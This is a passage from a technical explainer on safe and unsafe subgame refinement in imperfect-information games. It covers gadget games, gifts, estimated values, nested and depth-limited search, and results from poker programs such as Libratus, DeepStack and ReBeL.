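A program must not use the same gift twice. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of Coin Toss in which, after player one chooses to play, chance sends the game to one of two identical subgames with equal probability, and both players see which one. Under the blueprint, player two guesses heads and tails equally often in both subgames, so playing is worth 0 to player one whether the coin is heads or tails. Selling heads still earns 0.50, so the gift with heads is 0.50.

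Suppose player two refines only the first subgame and always guesses Tails there. Playing with heads is then worth 1 in that subgame and 0 in the other, an average of 0.50. Playing with tails is worth −1 and 0, an average of −0.50. Each average equals what player one would get by selling, so player one averages 0 over the whole game and the strategy is unexploitable.

If player two follows the same reasoning in the second subgame, they will always guess Tails in both. Playing with Heads is then worth 1, twice as much as selling. Only one subgame can occur in any round, but exploitability depends on what player two would do in each.

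In this example, the double spending cancels the improvement but doesn't make player two more exploitable. With slightly different payoffs, it does. Suppose that player one loses nothing by getting rid of a coin that landed tails, instead of losing 0.50. The value of the game to player one is then 0.25, and the blueprint is already optimal.

| Subgames in which player two always guesses Tails | Exploitability if selling tails loses 0.50 | Exploitability if selling tails costs nothing |
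|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last case, player one plays with heads and gets 1, and sells with tails and gets 0. The average payoff is 0.50, which is 0.25 more than the value of the game.

Each refinement on its own would have been safe. To keep the combination safe, the program has to limit the total increase across all the subgames, weighting each by the probability of reaching it. If r₁ and r₂ are the amounts by which the value with heads may rise in the two subgames, then

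½ × r₁ + ½ × r₂ ≤ 0.50.

A program that will refine only the first subgame can set r₁ to 1 and r₂ to 0. If it might refine either, it can set both to 0.50. With the original selling prices, the margins in each subgame are then 2a − 0.50 with heads and 1 − 2a with tails. Max-margin solving guesses Heads 3/8 of the time in both, which cuts exploitability from 0.25 to 0.125.

Any split of the gifts among subgames is safe if the shares don't add up to more than the total, but some splits are more useful than others. In one of Brown and Sandholm's smaller poker games, refinement begins after a chance event with 1,755 possible outcomes. They divided the gifts equally, which gave many subgames a share that refinement couldn't use and gave others less than it could have used.

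### What the guarantee assumes

Burch and colleagues proved their theorem for two-player zero-sum games. The proof limits what the opponent can win, which also limits what the program can lose only if one player's gain is the other's loss. With three players, one opponent can gain at another's expense, so an opponent's winnings need not equal the program's losses. Li and Huang (2026) write in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* that no comparable guarantee existed for three or more players acting independently, and they prove one that holds under certain conditions.

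The guarantee also covers only the player whose strategy the program refines. Li and Huang give an example in which player one can end the game immediately and win 1, or enter a subgame in which player two chooses between a draw and winning 1. In the blueprint, player one enters and player two takes the draw. If refinement makes player two take the win instead, player two is no more exploitable, because player one's best response is still to end the game and win 1. But by entering, player one now earns 2 less than that best response, instead of 1 less. The pair of strategies is therefore further from equilibrium, even though refining player two's strategy was safe.

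Both players must also have perfect recall, meaning that they never forget what they have seen or done. All positions in an opponent information set then share the same history of the opponent's observations and actions. Without perfect recall, the opponent's past choices could affect the relative probabilities of those positions, and the gadget could not leave those choices out.

The opponent's values for opting out must be its exact counterfactual best-response values against the blueprint. If they are too high, the program may accept a strategy that lets the opponent earn more than before. The program must also solve the gadget exactly. Burch and colleagues' analysis implies that if the values are exact but the solution is approximate, exploitability rises by at most the error in the solution.

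A program that refines its strategy several times during a game must build each refinement on the previous one. The first refinement changes how often the program takes each action, and therefore the odds of reaching later positions. It may also change what the opponent can earn from those positions. Kubicek and colleagues point out that safety depends on using odds and values that match the strategies the program actually used earlier in the game. If the program takes these numbers from the original blueprint instead, the guarantee no longer applies.

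Finally, the subgame must include the whole common-knowledge set. This is the smallest set of positions that both players know contains the true one, know that the other knows, and so on. Including only the positions the program considers possible is not enough, because the opponent may consider others possible, and how the opponent would play in those can affect the right strategy in the real one. In two-player Texas hold'em, the set contains at most about 1.6 million combinations of private cards, which easily fit in a computer's memory, but in dark chess it can be far too large to list.

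## Does the guarantee produce better strategies in practice?

Safe refinement guarantees only that a strategy will not become more exploitable, so it may bring no improvement. Unsafe refinement lacks this guarantee but may still reduce exploitability. Researchers have compared the two in games small enough to compute an exact best response, where they can measure exploitability as well as winnings against particular opponents.

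### Leduc poker

Burch and colleagues used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with only 936 information sets. The pack has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in one chip and gets one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns one card face up, and a second round follows. A player whose card matches the face-up card wins. Otherwise the higher card wins. Burch and colleagues treated the first round as the trunk, and each of the five ways to finish it without a fold led to a subgame.

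They began with a nearly perfect strategy, exploitable for less than 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chips per hand. They kept its first round and the opponent's values at the entry to each subgame, and deleted the rest. They then recomputed the second round with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that plays against itself many times and shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more.

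With the resolving gadget, exploitability kept falling towards zero as CFR ran for longer, roughly halving with four times as many iterations. With unsafe refinement, it levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand. More computing time could not lower it further, because the algorithm was optimising only against a fixed equilibrium opponent. As in rock-paper-scissors, many replies do equally well against such an opponent, and most of them are exploitable. The gadget added only about 0.1 per cent to the running time.

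Their other test started from a coarse blueprint, in which a player holding a jack could not tell a face-up queen from a face-up king, and a player holding a king could not tell a jack from a queen. The blueprint was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. The refined second-round strategy distinguished all the cards. Safe refinement cut exploitability to 0.33 within 200 iterations, and after 2,000 it ranged between 0.23 and 0.29. Unsafe refinement stayed at 0.39, slightly worse than the blueprint. Burch and colleagues say this figure is close to the blueprint's by coincidence, since in other situations unsafe refinement was sometimes less exploitable and sometimes much more exploitable.

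Burch and colleagues also played both refined strategies against the original blueprint. Unsafe refinement won about 0.004 chips per hand more than safe refinement, but it was exploitable for at least 0.10 more. They would therefore use unsafe refinement only with reliable information about how the opponent plays the first round.

### Flop and turn hold'em

In full no-limit hold'em, nobody can compute exploitability exactly, but it is possible to compute margins in a subgame near the end. Moravcik and colleagues did this with an improved version of Nyx, the runner-up in a no-limit event at the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. They refined about 2,000 subgames at the start of the last betting round and recorded the smallest margin in each. Schmid, one of the team, gives the averages in chips, with 100 chips to the big blind:

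- Max-margin solving: 101.49
- Resolving: 8.79
- Unsafe refinement: −518.5

In an average subgame, unsafe refinement made at least one of the opponent's hands worth about five big blinds more than before. Such a negative margin does not always raise exploitability, because a best responder may never reach the subgame with that hand, or may lose more with other hands than it gains with this one.

Brown and Sandholm measured the effect on exploitability directly in simplified versions of no-limit hold'em with only a few bet sizes. Flop hold'em ends after the betting that follows the first three face-up cards, and turn hold'em adds one more card and one more round of betting. In flop hold'em, each betting sequence on the flop has 1,286,792 information sets, which they sorted into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups for the blueprint. Refinement started when the flop was dealt and treated every hand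 separately. In turn hold'em, both the grouping and the refinement started one card later.

The table gives exploitability in mbb/h. The last column allows for gifts, shared between subgames so that the guarantee still holds.

| Game and number of card groups | Blueprint | Unsafe | Resolving | Max-margin | Max-margin with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop, 200 | 88.69 | 14.68 | 60.16 | 30.05 | 29.88 |
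| Small flop, 2,000 | 37.37 | 3.96 | 17.79 | 13.99 | 13.90 |
| Small flop, 30,000 | 9.13 | 0.55 | 5.41 | 4.34 | 4.15 |
| Large flop, 200 | 283.7 | 65.59 | 179.6 | 134.7 | 134.0 |
| Large flop, 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.22 | 101.7 | 77.89 | 72.22 |
| Large flop, 30,000 | 41.41 | 396.8 | 23.11 | 19.50 | 18.80 |
| Turn, 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 454.9 | 427.6 | 424.4 |
| Turn, 2,000 | 465.1 | 85.95 | 321.5 | 299.6 | 298.3 |
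| Turn, 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.34 | 251.8 | 234.4 | 233.5 |

The safe methods reduced exploitability in all nine cases, by 27% to 52% for resolving and 32% to 66% for max-margin solving. But in eight of the cases, unsafe refinement did much better than any safe method, cutting exploitability by 77% to 94%. In the other case, it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint.

The safe methods perform worse because the blueprint sets their limits. A coarse blueprint defends too little against some hands and too much against others. When it defends too much against a hand, the opponent gains very little from that hand, and a safe refinement has to keep it that way. The "always rock" blueprint is the extreme case, because no other strategy meets the safety condition. Unsafe refinement can defend less against those hands and more where the opponent is winning more.

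Its assumption about the opponent was also probably fairly accurate in these games. The blueprint did not group any cards before the flop, so its estimate of which hands an opponent would bring to the flop may have been quite good. The opponent could still punish many mistakes inside the subgame.

Brown and Sandholm cite the ninth case as an example of how variable unsafe refinement is, but do not identify a specific cause. One possible cause is that a better blueprint brings the assumed opponent closer to equilibrium, where more replies are nearly tied and small errors in the assumed probabilities can determine which one is chosen. Kubíček and colleagues also found that unsafe refinement got worse as blueprints improved. However, blueprint quality cannot be the whole explanation, because in the small flop game the blueprint with 30,000 groups was better still, and unsafe refinement cut its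 exploitability from 9.13 to 0.55.

This pattern could easily mislead a designer. In the large flop game, unsafe refinement was the best of these methods with 200 groups and with 2,000, and those results gave no sign that it would be the worst with a finer blueprint. In a game too large for exact measurement, the designer would have no way to know which row of the table applied.

Allowing for gifts helped only a little because the program had to divide each gift among so many subgames. Brown and Sandholm also tried giving every subgame the whole gift. This lowered exploitability further in all nine cases, for example from 233.5 to 175.5 in turn hold'em with 20,000 groups, but it weakened the guarantee.

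### Equal in the gadget, unequal in the game

Part of the gap between safe and unsafe refinement arises because the safety condition doesn't determine which equilibrium of the gadget game to use. A gadget game usually has many equilibria, all with the same value inside the gadget, so an ordinary algorithm doesn't distinguish between them. Kubíček and colleagues show that these equilibria can perform very differently in the full game.

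Their guessing game is a simple example. Player one earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for forfeiting. The blueprint forfeits half the time and guesses heads the other half, so it averages 0 if player two picks heads and −0.50 if player two picks tails.

A refinement is safe if player one averages at least 0 against heads and at least −0.50 against tails. The blueprint meets this condition, and so does any strategy that never forfeits. All of these strategies are solutions to the resolving gadget, because player two can do no better than opt out in both cases, and after that player one's guess doesn't affect the payoff. In the real game, player two cannot opt out, so the payoff depends on how player one guesses.

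Max-margin solving has only one solution here. If player one guesses heads with probability h and tails otherwise, the improvement over the blueprint is h against heads and (1 − h) + 0.50 against tails. These margins are equal when h = 0.75, where both are 0.75.

| Player one's strategy | Average against heads | Average against tails | Solves the resolving gadget? | Solves the max-margin gadget? | Exploitability |
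|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | −0.50 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Always heads | 1 | 0 | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| Heads 3/4, tails 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| Heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | No | 0 |

Max-margin solving improves both results by the same amount, so the new strategy keeps the blueprint's bias towards heads. The resolving gadget has no such bias. It allows both the perfect strategy and the blueprint, and which one the program finds depends on the algorithm.

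Max-margin solving can have several solutions too. In another game from the same paper, chance picks one of three states, A, B or C, with equal probability. Player one can tell only whether the state is A, and player two can tell only whether it is C. Both players choose heads or tails. In B and C, player one earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In A, player one earns 2 for a match, 1 for choosing heads against tails, and 0 for choosing tails against heads. In equilibrium, player one chooses heads two thirds of the time in A and half the time in B and C.

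Suppose the blueprint is correct in B and C but always chooses tails in A, which makes it exploitable for 4/9. Player one is already doing as well as possible against a player two who sees C, so the margin there cannot rise above 0. That margin is the smallest whatever player one does in A. Player one could therefore switch to the equilibrium, which is exploitable for 0, or keep choosing tails and remain exploitable for 4/9, and both strategies would count as solutions to either gadget.

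### Gadget game sequential equilibrium

In both games, the program can play badly where the gadget's opponent never goes. The remedy is to make the opponent go everywhere occasionally. Kubíček and colleagues first choose a prior p, which gives a positive probability to every choice that the gadget adds for the opponent. They then require the opponent to make each of those choices a with probability

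P(a) ≥ ε × p(a)

for some small number ε. A gadget game sequential equilibrium is an equilibrium of the gadget that these constrained solutions approach as ε shrinks to zero. It is still an ordinary solution to the gadget, so it is safe, but the program must also have a sensible reply at every entry.

In the game with three states, this is enough to find the perfect strategy. If player two has even a tiny chance of entering without knowing whether the state is A or B, player one has something to gain in A and does best by playing heads there two thirds of the time. In the guessing game, the refinement removes the worst solutions, those that forfeit, because either guess does better if player two enters. But if the prior makes heads and tails equally likely, any mixture of guesses still qualifies, and exploitability can be anything from 0 to 0.50.

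Kubíček and colleagues prove that for any equilibrium of the gadget, some gadget game sequential equilibrium is at least as good for the program at every entry. Searching only among the refined equilibria therefore doesn't exclude the best strategies. The theorem does not imply that every refined equilibrium beats every unrefined one, and the result still depends on the prior.

Kubíček and colleagues recommend taking the prior from the blueprint, so that the opponent is forced to enter the subgame mostly with hands it would have brought there under the blueprint. Unsafe refinement uses the same information but relies on it being true of the actual opponent. Used as a prior, the information only affects the choice among strategies that are already safe. Because the blueprint may never bring some hands to the subgame, the researchers set a minimum prior of 0.001 for each hand.

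Older refinements of Nash equilibrium typically require small mistakes at every decision in the game, which can make the calculation numerically unstable. A gadget adds only one opponent decision on any path, so the program needs to allow for a mistake only there. Kubíček and colleagues give two ways to do it:

- **Linear programming.** The usual program finds the strategy with the best worst-case result. The modified version adds a small reward for doing well at each entry, weighted by ε times the prior. If the answer is still optimal with ε set to zero, it is the desired equilibrium. If not, the program reduces ε and solves again.
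- **CFR.** At the gadget's added decisions, the opponent follows the strategy CFR has computed with weight 1 − ε and the prior with weight ε. Each iteration takes about as long as before, although the algorithm may need more of them.

### Results in three small games

Kubíček and colleagues tested the method in Leduc hold'em, in Goofspiel, where players use cards numbered 1 to 5 to bid secretly for prizes, and in Liar's dice with one four-sided die each. For each game, they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and generated 20 more at random. They then solved the subgames with no prior, with a uniform prior and with the blueprint as the prior.

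Adding a prior to an algorithm did not increase exploitability and often reduced it, sometimes by more than half. The resolving gadget benefited most. With the blueprint as its prior, it did at least as well as unsafe refinement, even with poor blueprints, where unsafe refinement had previously done better. It also kept the guarantee when the blueprint was good. If CFR stopped early, the result was no worse than without a prior.

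The better gadget varied by game. Without a prior, max-margin solving often beat resolving, as it had in all nine of Brown and Sandholm's hold'em cases, but resolving did better in Leduc hold'em when a prior was used.

Kubíček and colleagues also played the methods against one another in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice, using learned values to avoid searching to the end of the game. They judged each method by its win rate against its most difficult rival. Unsafe refinement did well in Goofspiel and poorly in Liar's dice, while max-margin solving, with or without a prior, did poorly in Goofspiel and well in Liar's dice. Resolving with the blueprint as its prior did well in both. These results suggest that resolving is less sensitive to the choice of game, though a handful of rivals is a much weaker test than a best response.

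### Resolving or max-margin?

Designers of strong programs had already begun to doubt that max-margin solving was the better method. *DeepStack* reports that the resolving gadget performed better in early testing, and the DeepStack poker program used a modified form of it. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* describes Obscuro, a superhuman dark chess program that builds both gadgets. If the opponent in the resolving gadget always opts out, the current strategy is already safe, and Obscuro uses max-margin solving to improve it. Otherwise it uses resolving. It may switch between the two several times while choosing a move.

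Researchers had often attributed this to inaccurate values. A program that estimates the opponent's values may set limits that no strategy can meet, and max-margin solving is more prone to fitting errors in the estimates. But max-margin solving can lose even when every value is exact, as the guessing game shows. The two explanations could both be true, and exact measurements support the newer one only in small games. Nobody has yet repeated Brown and Sandholm's hold'em comparison with the refined equilibria. Kubíček and colleagues leave that test, along with dark chess, for future work.

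Kubicek and colleagues later tested resolving with neural networks in place of tables. They used Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and Battleship on a two-by-two board, with blueprints from the beginning, middle and end of training. Every method improved the weak blueprints, and resolving improved them most. This may be partly because their learning algorithm tends to give every action some probability, much as the refined equilibria require. The comparison was not quite even, because they also stopped unsafe refinement from moving far from the blueprint.

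With the strongest blueprints in Leduc hold'em and Goofspiel, however, resolving made the strategy slightly more exploitable. The theorem rules this out only if the program solves the gadget and has the right values, but training stopped after a limited time, and errors in earlier subgames carried over into later ones. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability rose at first because the opponent's decision to enter or opt out started at random and the network had to learn it. Exploitability then fell, but settled a little above the blueprint's. Kubicek and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to noise in the network's estimates of the payoffs for opting out.

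## What happens when the values used for refinement are estimates?

Safe refinement needs the opponent's exact counterfactual best-response value at every entry to the subgame. To calculate these values, a program has to work out the opponent's best play through everything that could follow. In full no-limit hold'em, that is feasible only near the end of a hand, so earlier on the program has to use estimates, which introduce error. Further error arises because the program stops solving before it reaches an exact equilibrium of the gadget game, faces bets that the blueprint doesn't include, and often cannot search to the end of the game.

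### Errors in the opt-out values and in the solution

The opponent's average result in self-play is a convenient substitute for the best-response value, because CFR computes it anyway. It is never higher than the best-response value and usually a little lower. Burch and colleagues proved a bound for a program that uses these self-play values as the payoffs for opting out of the resolving gadget:

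increase in exploitability ≤ (n − 1) × ε_S + ε_R

- n is the number of opponent information sets at the entry to the subgame.
- ε_S is the most the opponent could gain at any one of them by switching from its blueprint strategy to a best response.
- ε_R is how exploitable the program's new strategy is within the gadget game.

Suppose the opponent may hold any of three hands. Each earns 0 in self-play, but would earn 0.01 against the blueprint with best play. (These values include the probability of being dealt the hand.) The gadget gives the opponent 0 for opting out. Against the blueprint, the three hands could earn a total of 0.03, so a solution with an error of 0.005 may allow a total of 0.035. The gadget allows one hand to earn this whole amount while the other two earn 0. The value of that hand then rises from 0.01 to 0.035, so an opponent who enters the subgame only with that hand gains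 0.025, which is 2 × 0.01 + 0.005.

The first term grows with the number of hands, but it describes a worst case in which small errors on many hands all end up on a single hand. *DeepStack* acknowledges that the theory calls for best-response values, but reports that self-play values often work as well or better. Kubicek and colleagues use self-play values in their neural version of resolving for the same reason.

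### Aiming for equilibrium values

Refinement can sometimes do better with values other than the blueprint's exact ones. Let σ* be the least exploitable strategy the program could reach by changing only its play in the subgames. If the program knew what the opponent could earn against σ* at each entry to a subgame, it could use those values as limits and refine each subgame separately, and the combined strategy would be no more exploitable than σ*. In a large game σ* is unknown, but its values may be easier to estimate than the strategy itself.

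Brown and Sandholm proved a bound for max-margin solving with such estimates:

exploitability of the new strategy ≤ exploitability of σ* + 2Δ

Here Δ is the largest error in the estimates at any entry to any refined subgame. The theorem applies to games where players take no private actions, although chance may deal them private cards. One Δ arises because σ* itself may appear to exceed the estimated limits by Δ, so max-margin solving may accept a strategy that does too. The other arises because the estimate may already be too high by Δ.

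In Coin Toss, σ* guesses Heads a quarter of the time. Playing is then worth 0.50 to player one with heads and −0.50 with tails. Suppose the program estimates these values as 0.60 and −0.60, so that Δ is 0.10. If player two guesses Heads with probability q, the margins are:

- With heads: 0.60 − (1 − 2q) = 2q − 0.40
- With tails: −0.60 − (2q − 1) = 0.40 − 2q

The two margins are equal when q = 0.20. Player one's best response is then to play with heads for 0.60 and sell with tails for −0.50, which averages 0.05. So the strategy is exploitable for 0.05, well within the bound of 0.20. If both estimates were instead 0.10 too high, the errors would cancel and max-margin solving would find the perfect strategy.

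The Coin Toss blueprint is a poor strategy, and its exact values of 0 and 0.50 differ from the right values of 0.50 and −0.50 by as much as 1. Max-margin solving with the blueprint's values produced a strategy exploitable for 0.375, a worse result than with rough estimates of the right values.

Brown and Sandholm found the same pattern in flop hold'em, where player two wins about 37 mbb/h with perfect play. They solved an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game. Its strategies were poor, since a best responder could win 112 mbb/h against player one's strategy and 21 against player two's. Yet the value they estimated from the abstraction was 35 mbb/h, an error of only about 2. This is probably because both players used the same coarse view of the cards, so their mistakes partly cancelled.

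Their estimates therefore come from an opponent who plays as well as possible within the abstraction, rather than one who can use every detail of the full game. The table compares the exploitability, in mbb/h, of unsafe refinement, the best method with a full guarantee, and resolving with these estimates. The last column adds gifts and an allowance for uncertainty in the estimates.

| Game and number of card groups | Unsafe | Max-margin with gifts, exact values | Resolving with estimates | Estimates, gifts and uncertainty |
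|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop, 200 | 14.68 | 29.88 | 11.66 | 10.21 |
| Small flop, 2,000 | 3.96 | 13.90 | 6.26 | 5.80 |
| Small flop, 30,000 | 0.55 | 4.15 | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| Large flop, 200 | 65.59 | 134.0 | 52.62 | 49.33 |
| Large flop, 2,000 | 38.22 | 72.22 | 41.93 | 38.52 |
| Large flop, 30,000 | 396.8 | 18.80 | 30.09 | 9.84 |
| Turn, 200 | 130.4 | 424.4 | 120.6 | 116.8 |
| Turn, 2,000 | 85.95 | 298.3 | 89.43 | 85.80 |
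| Turn, 20,000 | 79.34 | 233.5 | 76.44 | 72.59 |

Refinement with estimates produced less exploitable strategies than refinement with exact values in eight of the nine cases, often by a wide margin. The exception was the large flop game with 30,000 groups, where using estimates still reduced exploitability below the blueprint's 41.41 and avoided the failure of unsafe refinement. However, bad estimates can make a program more exploitable than its blueprint. Brown and Sandholm note that a designer could prevent this by adding the original safety condition as a further constraint, but that again requires the blueprint's exact values.

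The allowance for uncertainty deals with limits that are too rigid. Suppose the program estimates that one opponent hand is worth 1 and another is worth 10. One strategy would lower these values to 0.99 and 9.99. Another would raise the first to 1.01 and lower the second to 0. Every safe method picks the first strategy because the second exceeds a limit by 0.01, even though that limit is a guess. Brown and Sandholm instead draw each opt-out payoff at random from a range around the estimate and show the result only to the opponent. Exceeding the estimate slightly then hurts the program only slightly. With 30,000 groups, this change alone cut exploitability from 30.09 to 10.54 in the large flop game but raised it from 2.42 to 3.43 in the small flop game.

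### Moves missing from the blueprint

When an opponent bets an amount that is missing from the blueprint, programs traditionally round it to a known size. Nested solving instead computes a reply to the actual bet. The program builds a subgame that starts immediately after the bet, solves it and adds the solution to its blueprint. It repeats this process if the opponent makes another unforeseen bet.

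To do this safely, the program would need the value of the unforeseen bet against the blueprint, which has no reply to it. It could create a reply by rounding, but rounding is so exploitable that its values would make poor limits. Brown and Sandholm give up the guarantee and use an estimate of what the opponent could have earned with the best known bet. They then compute a new strategy meant to keep the opponent from gaining anything by choosing an unusual size. They found that the blueprint needs only a few good bets for this estimate to be accurate.

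Unsafe refinement cannot start after an unforeseen bet, because the blueprint gives no probability that the opponent would make that bet with each hand. The program has to go back to the decision before the bet and solve every alternative again. If the bet was the first action, it has to solve the entire game.

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods in flop hold'em. One player could bet half the pot, three quarters of the pot or the full pot. The other player's blueprint did not include the three-quarter bet.

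| Response to the three-quarter bet | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Rounding at random to a half-pot or full-pot bet | 1,465 |
| Nested resolving | 150.2 |
| Unsafe refinement from before the bet | 148.3 |
| Nested max-margin | 122.0 |
| Nested max-margin with gifts | 119.1 |

Even the worst alternative was almost ten times less exploitable than rounding, and the choice of refinement method made far less difference than dropping rounding did.

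Nested solving was a central part of Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's program for no-limit hold'em. In January 2017, Libratus beat four top specialists by an average of 147 mbb/h over 120,000 hands, the first time a program had beaten top humans at the game. It followed a detailed precomputed strategy for the first two of the four betting rounds and began nested solving in the third, because each subgame ran to the end of the hand and would have been too large to solve earlier.

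### Stopping before the end of the game

To refine its play early in the game, a program needs to stop searching at some depth and assign a value to each position it reaches there. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors doubles the stakes, rock is worth 0 against the 40-40-20 equilibrium mix, but −1 if player two always replies with paper and 2 if player two always replies with scissors. Player two's best reply depends on how often player one throws rock, which is what the search is trying to decide. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) makes the general point that even if both players follow an equilibrium after the cut-off, the value of a position depends on the strategies they used to reach it.

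Brown and colleagues solve this problem by giving the opponent one more choice at the cut-off. Each option is a complete strategy for the rest of the game, and the opponent must choose the same one at all positions it cannot tell apart. In this example, the options could be "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". Player one's search then has to account for all three, and 40-40-20 is the only mix that earns at least 0 against each of them.

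Leaving out one of the opponent's options can lead to large losses. If the search gave the opponent only "always rock" and "always paper", it would choose paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%, which earns 0.40 against either. A real opponent could reply with scissors and win an average of 1.60.

Brown and colleagues prove that the method finds an equilibrium strategy for the subgame under demanding conditions. The program must have followed an equilibrium strategy up to that point and must have the opponent's best-response values at the entry. It also needs the value of every cut-off position for every deterministic strategy the opponent could follow from there, assuming that the program continues with its equilibrium strategy. In practice, they replace the unknown equilibrium with a blueprint and offer the opponent only a few options. The opponent chooses separately at each information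 set, so even ten options at each of 100 information sets allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

In flop hold'em, the method computed a response to an opening bet that was missing from the blueprint, searching only to the end of the first betting round. With a single value per position, the response was more exploitable than rounding the bet to one in the blueprint. With 16 values, it was almost as good as a strategy computed with the bet included from the start, and the subgame was about 10,000 times smaller than one that ran to the end of the game.

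They also built Modicum, a no-limit hold'em program that needed only 700 core-hours of preparation and played on a four-core processor. The table gives its winnings against two champions of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, in mbb/h with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
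| Search with several values per position | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

### Value networks over beliefs

Another solution is to make the players' beliefs part of the position. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) explain this with a card game in which neither player can see their own card. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card. A referee who can see the cards then picks an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Both players can use the announcements to work out how likely each card now is.

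If the players know each other's strategies, this game is strategically the same as the ordinary one, but it has no private information. A position consists of the public actions and the probability that each player holds each card, and it has a single value in equilibrium, as a chess position does. However, its description is much larger, with 104 probabilities when two players each hold one card from a 52-card pack.

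*DeepStack* estimates these values with a neural network. The network takes in the pot size, the face-up cards and the probability of each hand for both players, and returns a value for every hand. The program solves a new subgame each time it has to act, rather than storing a complete strategy, and uses only two lists to do so. One gives the probability that it would have reached this point with each hand, and the other limits what the opponent may earn with each hand. After its own action or a new face-up card, the program updates both lists from its latest solution. It changes neither after an opponent's action, so it doesn't need to round unusual bets.

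*DeepStack* states that the resulting strategy is exploitable for less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is a limit on the error of the values at the cut-off, T is the number of CFR iterations in each search, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Four times as many iterations halve the second term, but more computing cannot reduce the first.

The theorem assumes that the error stays below ε for every set of beliefs the search reaches. Training reduces the average error over a sample of situations, which is a weaker property. Go programs, for example, can badly misjudge unusual positions. The program also departs from the theorem by considering only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything, so that it can act within five seconds. *DeepStack* acknowledges that this voids the guarantee. The program nevertheless beat 33 professional players by an average of 492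 mbb/h over 44,852 hands.

DeepStack's developers trained the main networks on millions of randomly generated poker situations. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained their program, ReBeL, on situations that came up when it played against itself. In a simplified form of hold'em, they found that a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while self-play training reduced exploitability to about the level reached by 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game.

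ReBeL has no gadget game. During a real match, it doesn't know the opponent's strategy, so it cannot know the correct beliefs. Taking them from its final solution would be unsafe refinement, so it picks one CFR iteration at random and uses the beliefs from that iteration. The reply may be "always rock" or "always paper" depending on the iteration, but the average over all choices is close to an equilibrium. An opponent cannot exploit a particular reply without knowing which iteration ReBeL picked.

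Brown and colleagues prove that ReBeL approximates an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, with an error that depends on the accuracy of the value network and the number of iterations. Their proof that training produces accurate values assumes an idealised network that stores the latest value for each set of beliefs it was trained on and returns 0 for any other, whereas a real network has to generalise. In Liar's dice with one six-sided die per player, ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.024, compared with 0.002 for CFR run on the whole game for the same number of iterations. In no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of the specialists who had faced Libratus, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69.

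Student of Games (Schmid et al., 2023) combines search with learned values and uses one learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information. In *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubíček and Lisý (2025) point out that Student of Games, DeepStack and ReBeL all need the rules of the game to build a search tree and track beliefs.

### Learned models of the game

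Kubíček and Lisý's own program, LAMIR, learns a model of the game from complete records of play. Its networks predict which actions are legal, what each player will know next, what the payoff is and whether the game has ended. To keep the search small, LAMIR also learns to sort each player's information sets into a limited number of groups. It then runs CFR inside this learned game, using the resolving gadget, and lets both players choose among continuations where the search stops.

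In two small games, LAMIR with enough groups was less exploitable than a strategy trained without search by Regularized Nash Dynamics, the method behind an expert-level Stratego program. In five-card Goofspiel, LAMIR was still somewhat exploitable even when every information set had its own group, mainly because of errors in the predicted payoffs. In 15-card Goofspiel, where more than 10¹⁸ positions can be consistent with the players' shared knowledge, LAMIR won 80% of its games against Regularized Nash Dynamics with one way of grouping the information sets and 62% with another.

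The theory only partly covers these results. Grouping can make a player in the learned game forget things that a real player would remember, and CFR does not always converge in such games. Kubíček and Lisý expect it to converge for Goofspiel, but have no such assurance for Battleship, dark chess or Stratego. Where CFR does converge, it finds an equilibrium of the learned game, which may differ from the real one. LAMIR's model also leaves out chance events during play, so the method is not suited to poker.

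The neural version of resolving that Kubicek and colleagues developed in 2026 plays each simulated game to the end, so it needs no values at a cut-off. But it must sample the hidden positions from which the subgame might start, so they train a network to generate sequences of actions that could have led to the current situation. In ordinary self-play, how often each sequence appears would depend on the opponent's blueprint strategy, so they reweight the training examples to remove the opponent's probabilities, as the gadget requires. They also keep training the network as the program refines its strategy, so that the network's probabilities stay up to date.

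## Can separately computed refinements combine into an exploitable strategy?

A program refines its play in one situation at a time, but its exploitability depends on what it would do in all of them. The safety theorem connects these local refinements to overall exploitability only if each subgame includes the whole common-knowledge set. When that set is too large to list, the program has to leave some of it out, and refinements that are each correct on their own may together make it far more exploitable. A program that considers the whole game can also end up with an exploitable strategy if it restarts its calculation in each situation, because it may choose a different equilibrium each time.

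### Orders of knowledge

*Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) uses a number game to show how these sets grow. Chance picks a number n from 1 to 100. Player one learns n/2 rounded down, and player two learns (n + 1)/2 rounded down. They then choose heads or tails at the same time, for stakes that depend on n.

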